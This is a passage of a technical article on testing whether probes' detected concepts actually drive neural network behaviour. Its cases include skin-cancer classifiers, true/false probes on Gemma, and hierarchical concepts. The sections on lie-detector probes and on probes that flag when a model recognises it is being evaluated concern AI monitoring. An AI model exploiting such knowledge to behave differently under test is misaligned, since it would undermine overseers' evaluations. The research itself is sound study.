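The support for ICON is weaker than this summary suggests. None of the changes in error was significant, so the resampling check did not separate ICON's concepts from the probe's. Blood pressure narrowly missed the threshold, and income missed it by a little more. The independence test also controls for age, and ICON similarly assigns to age the variance that age shares with weaker concepts, so the two would tend to agree. The firmer finding is that the network's accuracy did not noticeably depend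 on any of the six concepts the researchers could resample.

Shah and Peters proved that no independence test can work in every situation when the control variables are continuous. If a test has a false alarm rate of at most 5% for every possible distribution of the data, it also detects any real link at most 5% of the time. Their measure avoids this limit by assuming that the predictions in steps 1 and 2 are accurate enough. Like the causal concept effect, it can miss a link whose positive and negative effects cancel.

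### The unexplained share

ICON measures how much of a layer its concepts leave unexplained. With that measure, the people in Adebayo and colleagues' study would at least have known that something might be missing from their list. In the skin-cancer networks, the unexplained share was about 80% or more at every hidden layer. At the output, it was about 55% for the clean network and 42% for the network trained with the lens in 40% of melanomas.

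ICON can't distinguish between two possible causes of unexplained variance. The network may use something not on the list of concepts, or it may represent a listed concept non-linearly. For example, white and black rulers have opposite effects on the activation in version C of the small skin classifier. If both colours were equally common, ICON would explain none of the activation's variance with a single label for rulers, but all of it with a separate label for each colour.

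ICON also works only from correlations, even when it includes every relevant concept. If the ruler has a large share at the output, the score varies with rulers in the auditing photographs after ICON has accounted for the concepts ranked above the ruler. An unlisted property that accompanies rulers, such as the lighting in one clinic, could produce the same share. Rane and colleagues therefore treat ICON's results as hypotheses for targeted tests. One such test could be to edit the rulers out of the photographs.

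## Applying concept tests to language models

Concepts such as truthfulness, logical validity and "this is an evaluation" are harder to isolate than a ruler in a photograph. The tester usually gets the labels by writing or choosing prompts, so prompts with different labels may also differ in length, topic or wording. The output is also harder to measure. A skin classifier gives one cancer score, but a language model generates text, and the tester has to decide what in that text counts as using the concept.

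How a probe should be tested also depends on its purpose. A probe used only to detect whether a concept is present should be tested on prompts like those it will be used on. If the probe is meant to explain the model's behaviour, an intervention is needed to test whether that behaviour depends on the concept. In version B of the small skin classifier, for example, a probe detects every ruler, but the network's output does not depend on them, so it would be wrong to explain that output by the presence of rulers.

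### Prompts that give the label away

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports that differences in task format entirely explained why probes could separate deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abductive reasoning means inferring the most likely explanation). The probes reached 100% accuracy about 80% of the way through the network, and a test that shuffled the labels 5,000 times gave p < 0.0002. However, the model's own reasoning did not vary between the three modes, and causal experiments showed no link between the separation and the reasoning.

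The shuffling test missed the problem, just as it misses a ruler probe that actually recognises clinics. A probe that recognises only the format would work as a detector as long as each kind of reasoning appeared in its usual format, but it could fail if someone phrased a deductive problem like an inductive one.

A balanced design can prevent this. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) describes a set of arguments built from every combination of 2 vocabularies, 48 subjects, 14 families of sentence templates and 8 argument forms. From the rule "if A, then B", the argument "A, therefore B" is valid and "B, therefore A" is not, although both use the same words. The researchers removed 32 faulty arguments from the original 10,752, which left 2,680 in each of four groups (valid or invalid, with or without a negation in the second half of the rule). A probe therefore can't predict validity from that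 negation. This balance matters because text probes learn whatever accompanies the concept in their training data, as Klein found with comments about food and service.

### Taking a true/false probe apart

Even a probe that detects the right concept may combine information the model uses with information it doesn't. Researchers can try to separate the two with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary:

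h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each direction dᵢ is a feature, and fᵢ is how active it is. Training keeps most of the fᵢ at zero for any one text, in the hope that each feature will then have a single recognisable meaning. A linear probe with weights w has the score

w · h ≈ f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + f₃(w · d₃) + …,

so its score divides into one contribution per feature.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied a concept test to a true/false probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using a dictionary of 16,384 features at layer 20. The model received factual statements about cities, inventors, chemical symbols and similar subjects, with an instruction to answer incorrectly. The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. To measure behaviour, the researchers subtracted the logit for "False" from the logit for "True" and counted how often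 an edit reversed the sign of the difference.

One ranking of the features used the size of w · dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe's weights. Another used the gradient of the model's answer with respect to the feature's activity. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance would give fewer than one.

The researchers then subtracted groups of features from the activations. Removing features near the top of both rankings changed 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. Every answer was still "True" or "False", so the edits had not simply broken the model. The gap narrowed when the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing the shared features changed 12.2% of answers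 and removing the probe-only features changed 8.5%, so the probe-only features also affected the output.

The next table compares ways of choosing what to remove, with results averaged over five runs. The last column shows how much the edit changed the probe's score, relative to the score's original size.

| Removed from the activations | Answers changed | Shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% | – |
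| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 shared features | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe's weights | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The first row shows that the probe's direction does affect the answers. Identifying the important features from the weights alone failed because the weights don't reflect how active each feature is. For example, a feature with w · d = 0.9 and an activity of 0.1 contributes 0.09 to the score, while one with w · d = 0.3 and an activity of 4 contributes 1.2, even though its weight is a third as large. When Tiwari and colleagues chose features by their contribution to the score, 16 of them had almost the same effect as the whole direction. The finding is therefore narrower than the paper's title suggests.

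Weights can also be unstable. The researchers left out a logistic regression probe because its most important features depended on the penalty for large weights. Its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% as the penalty changed, but its top features did not stay the same. About 23 of the top 30 features found without a penalty remained in the top 30 with a weak penalty, and only about 4 remained with the strongest. Any of these probes might work as a detector, but they would lead to different explanations.

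The edits may not have removed the model's knowledge of what is true. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features turned 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Part of this imbalance arose because the model had answered "True" 710 times before the edit. But the edit still changed 12% of the "True" answers and only 4% of the "False" ones. This could happen if the edit lowered the "True" logit for every statement, whether true or not. Comparing the gap in logits between true and false statements before and after the edit would test this directly. The study also covers only one model, one layer and one task.

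For a lie detector, a difference between the probe's score and the model's answer is useful, because a probe that merely repeated the answer would add nothing. The model was instructed to answer incorrectly, and its answers matched the facts only 40% of the time, while the probe separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a weaker link between a truth probe and the output in another model, Minerva-7B. A linear probe distinguished true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy, but an edit based on that probe changed the generated text in only 3 cases, no more than a control edit based on an unrelated token. An edit using a direction chosen by a different method did affect the text, so the result shows that this probe's direction was poorly suited to changing the output, not that the model ignored whether the premise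 was true.

### Toxic input and harmless output

A probe may rely partly on features that have no effect on the model's next token. For a toxicity probe on Gemma-2-2B, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* reports that removing the features that supported only the probe lowered its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing any next tokens. Removing the features that supported only the next token changed it every time and lowered the probe's score by less than 1. Removing the features that supported both lowered the probe's score by 66 and changed 38% of next tokens. The effects were harder to separate for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed 25% of next tokens.

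The next token is a narrow measure of behaviour. Removing features that were chosen because they support a particular token should change that token, and an unchanged token doesn't rule out an effect later in the answer. The study gives the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message and then describes what the platform did. The model may continue with the harmless word "removed" while its activations still reveal the toxic quotation. A probe that flags this text is correct as a detector of toxic input but gives a false positive as a predictor of toxic replies.

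### Recognising an evaluation and mentioning it

When the behaviour being tested is a whole passage of text, researchers often ask a second language model to judge it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* compares such judgements with a probe for whether a prompt looks like a test, in six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters.

The researchers first tested how well the probe separated 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, from 100 prompts in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Its AUC at the best layer was above 0.70 for every model. They then generated three responses from each model to each of 1,000 MASK prompts, and a judge model scored from 0 to 3 how clearly the text showed awareness of being evaluated. The rank correlation between the probe's score for a prompt and the judge's score stayed below 0.19 in absolute value at every layer of every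 model.

These results are compatible because the AUC compares prompts from two sources, while the correlation compares prompts within one source, where every prompt comes from an evaluation. Similarly, height separates adults from toddlers but does little to predict which adults will mention their age.

The judge's scores also limit how high the correlation can be, because at least 93.9% of them were 0 for every model. If a share p of the responses get a score above 0, and we treat all of those scores as equal, then

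rank correlation ≈ √(3p(1 − p)) × (2 × AUC − 1),

where the AUC is for predicting which responses score above 0. For Olmo3-32B, p was 6.1%, so even a perfect predictor would have a correlation of only 0.41, and one with an AUC of 0.70 would have 0.17. For Nemotron3-49B, only 5 of the 3,000 responses scored above 0, which limits the correlation to about 0.07. A correlation below 0.19 is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the probe and the text disagree.

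The probe's strongest correlation with the judge's scores was higher than the strongest for random directions in only two of the six models, Qwen3-32B (0.188 against 0.134) and Olmo3-7B (0.159 against 0.124). This baseline was strict, since it used the highest value over several random draws, but the probe was still of little use for predicting which responses would mention a test.

The judge's scores also depend on its instructions. The researchers rescored the same responses from 0 to 100 using a second judge with looser instructions. For the versions of Olmo3 trained to follow instructions or reason, the share of responses scoring above 0 rose from 3–6% to 57–67%. Most of the extra responses that the researchers read discussed the role assigned by the prompt and didn't mention a test. The second judge's scores correlated just as weakly with the probe.

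The high AUC could partly reflect differences in topic, style and length between MASK and WildChat prompts. The researchers argue that such a surface explanation is unlikely because they built the probe from pairs of prompts that differed only in words about testing or ordinary use. These matched pairs help define the probe's direction, but the differences between the two test sources could still affect its AUC.

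A detector for evaluation prompts can work despite the weak correlation, because it does not need the model to mention the evaluation, but it could fail on a different benchmark. For Nemotron3-49B, averaging over tokens gave an AUC of about 0.3 in the middle layers on MASK, because the direction that identified evaluations in two other benchmarks was reversed there. A detector with a threshold set on those two benchmarks would flag the ordinary conversations more often than the evaluations.

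### Valid arguments and plausible conclusions

An argument can be valid and still have an absurd conclusion. "All mammals can fly, dogs are mammals, so dogs can fly" is valid, although its first premise is false. A probe for validity may detect plausibility instead if the valid examples tend to have believable conclusions.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2026), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, found that language models' directions for validity and plausibility were strongly aligned, and that moving the activations along one direction biased judgements of the other. They also built vectors that separate the two concepts, which reduced the influence of plausibility and made the models' reasoning more accurate. A validity detector should therefore be tested on valid arguments with absurd conclusions and invalid arguments with believable ones. If an edit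 to "validity" changes a model's verdict, the change could be partly due to plausibility.

Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava (2026) ask whether a direction that reveals logical validity also drives the model's behaviour. Klein cites their study as evidence that a probe can accurately detect information the model doesn't use.

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on pairs of yes-or-no questions, each consisting of an original and a logically equivalent version. On short problems about relations between words, the best probe recovered the correct answer with an AUC of 1.00 for the originals and 0.92 to 1.00 for the equivalents, even though the model answered "yes" almost every time.

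A model may give the same answer to every question even though it uses information about the correct answer, because a strong default can outweigh that information. The study describes the output as a default towards "yes" plus a signal that depends on the question. Suppose the default adds 3 to the margin for "yes", and the signal adds 1 when "yes" is correct and subtracts 1 when "no" is correct. The margin is then 4 when "yes" is correct and 2 when "no" is correct. The model always answers "yes", but the signal changes the margin every time and ranks every question whose answer is "yes" above every question whose answer is "no". A tester should therefore compare the margins as well as the answers.

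Copying late-layer activations from the run on the original question into the run on its equivalent often restored the original answer. Those activations therefore affect the model's output, though they contain other information besides the probed direction. Whichever explanation is right, someone who only wants the correct answer to short problems of this kind could take it from the probe.

### Cities, countries and continents

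In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) used the same directions to measure both reading and influence. They studied hierarchies in which each item has one parent, such as Tokyo, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia. They learned a linear map from an item's activations at one layer to its parent's activations at a later layer, then worked backwards to get a direction for each parent, such as "part of Japan".

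Accuracy is the share of items whose activations best match the direction for the correct parent. To measure what they call causality, the researchers subtract that direction, add the direction for another parent, and count how often the model then gives the new parent a higher probability than the correct one.

| Accuracy / causality | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.76 / 0.55 |
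| Research topics | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.58 / 0.12 |
| People | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.85 / 0.25 |
| Organisations | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.46 |
| Organisms | 0.90 / 0.65 | 0.80 / 0.12 |

For organisms, the directions in Qwen3 14B identified the right parent 80% of the time but redirected the model's answer only 12% of the time. Both measures passed their controls. Across the four models in the study, accuracy fell from 0.74–0.84 to below 0.02 when the researchers shuffled the parents at test time. In Llama 3.1 8B, random directions had a causality of 0.001, compared with 0.56 for the actual directions of the same length.

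Qwen3 14B can have a low causality score and still use its knowledge of organisms. The researchers kept only items for which the models could already name the parent, so this information must reach the output somehow. It may travel along other directions, or the edit may have been too weak. The score also counts only complete reversals, so an edit that reduces the old parent's lead from 90 points to 10 counts as a failure despite its large effect.

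Sakata and colleagues also trained directions on one domain and tested them on another. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy often stayed fairly high, while causality fell sharply, sometimes almost to zero. A detector may therefore work in a new domain even when an explanation based on the same direction does not.

Some edits had effects beyond the relation they targeted. After an edit that replaced Israel with Morocco as the parent of the city of Tiberias, Llama 3.1 8B also favoured Northern Africa over Western Asia and Africa over Asia. The overall figures make it less clear that such changes reflect a coherent hierarchy. When the new country was on another continent, the country changed in 30% of cases and the continent in 63%, so the continent changed without the country in at least a third of cases. The direction for a country probably also contains information about its continent.

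### Changing one concept at a time

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether features that identify separate concepts can also be used to change those concepts separately. They generated sentences with known labels for voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area, and ran them through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They compared linear probes with several kinds of sparse autoencoder.

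The autoencoders' features looked well separated when judged by correlations. Most features predicted only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and predicting it as well as possible generally took about ten of them. Linear probes identified the concepts better than the autoencoders did unless two concepts were almost perfectly correlated in the training data. If a tester knows which concept to look for and has labels, a probe is the better detector.

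The researchers then set the best autoencoder feature for each concept to five times its usual maximum and used probes on the model's last layer to measure what changed. Their selectivity score divides the change in the intended concept by the total change in the others. Average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the autoencoder and the training data. At 0.25, the other concepts together changed four times as much as the intended one. Because that total covers seven to nine values, such as "past" and "passive", each changed about half as much as the intended concept on average. A few features scored much higher than average.

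Interactions between features do not explain the side effects. Suppose one feature raises "science" by 2 and "positive" by 1, and another raises "positive" by 3. If using both raises "positive" by 4, the features do not interact, but the first still affects two concepts. Mueller and colleagues found that sums of the separate effects explained at least 98% of the variation in the combined effects.

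The experiment used simple artificial sentences and measured effects with probes instead of generated text. Raising a feature to five times its usual maximum may also produce activations on which the probes are unreliable. Even so, a tester who changes a "sentiment" feature and sees the model's answer change should check whether tense, voice and subject area also changed before attributing the result to sentiment. The check is unnecessary when the feature is only used to find negative reviews, because detection doesn't change the activations.
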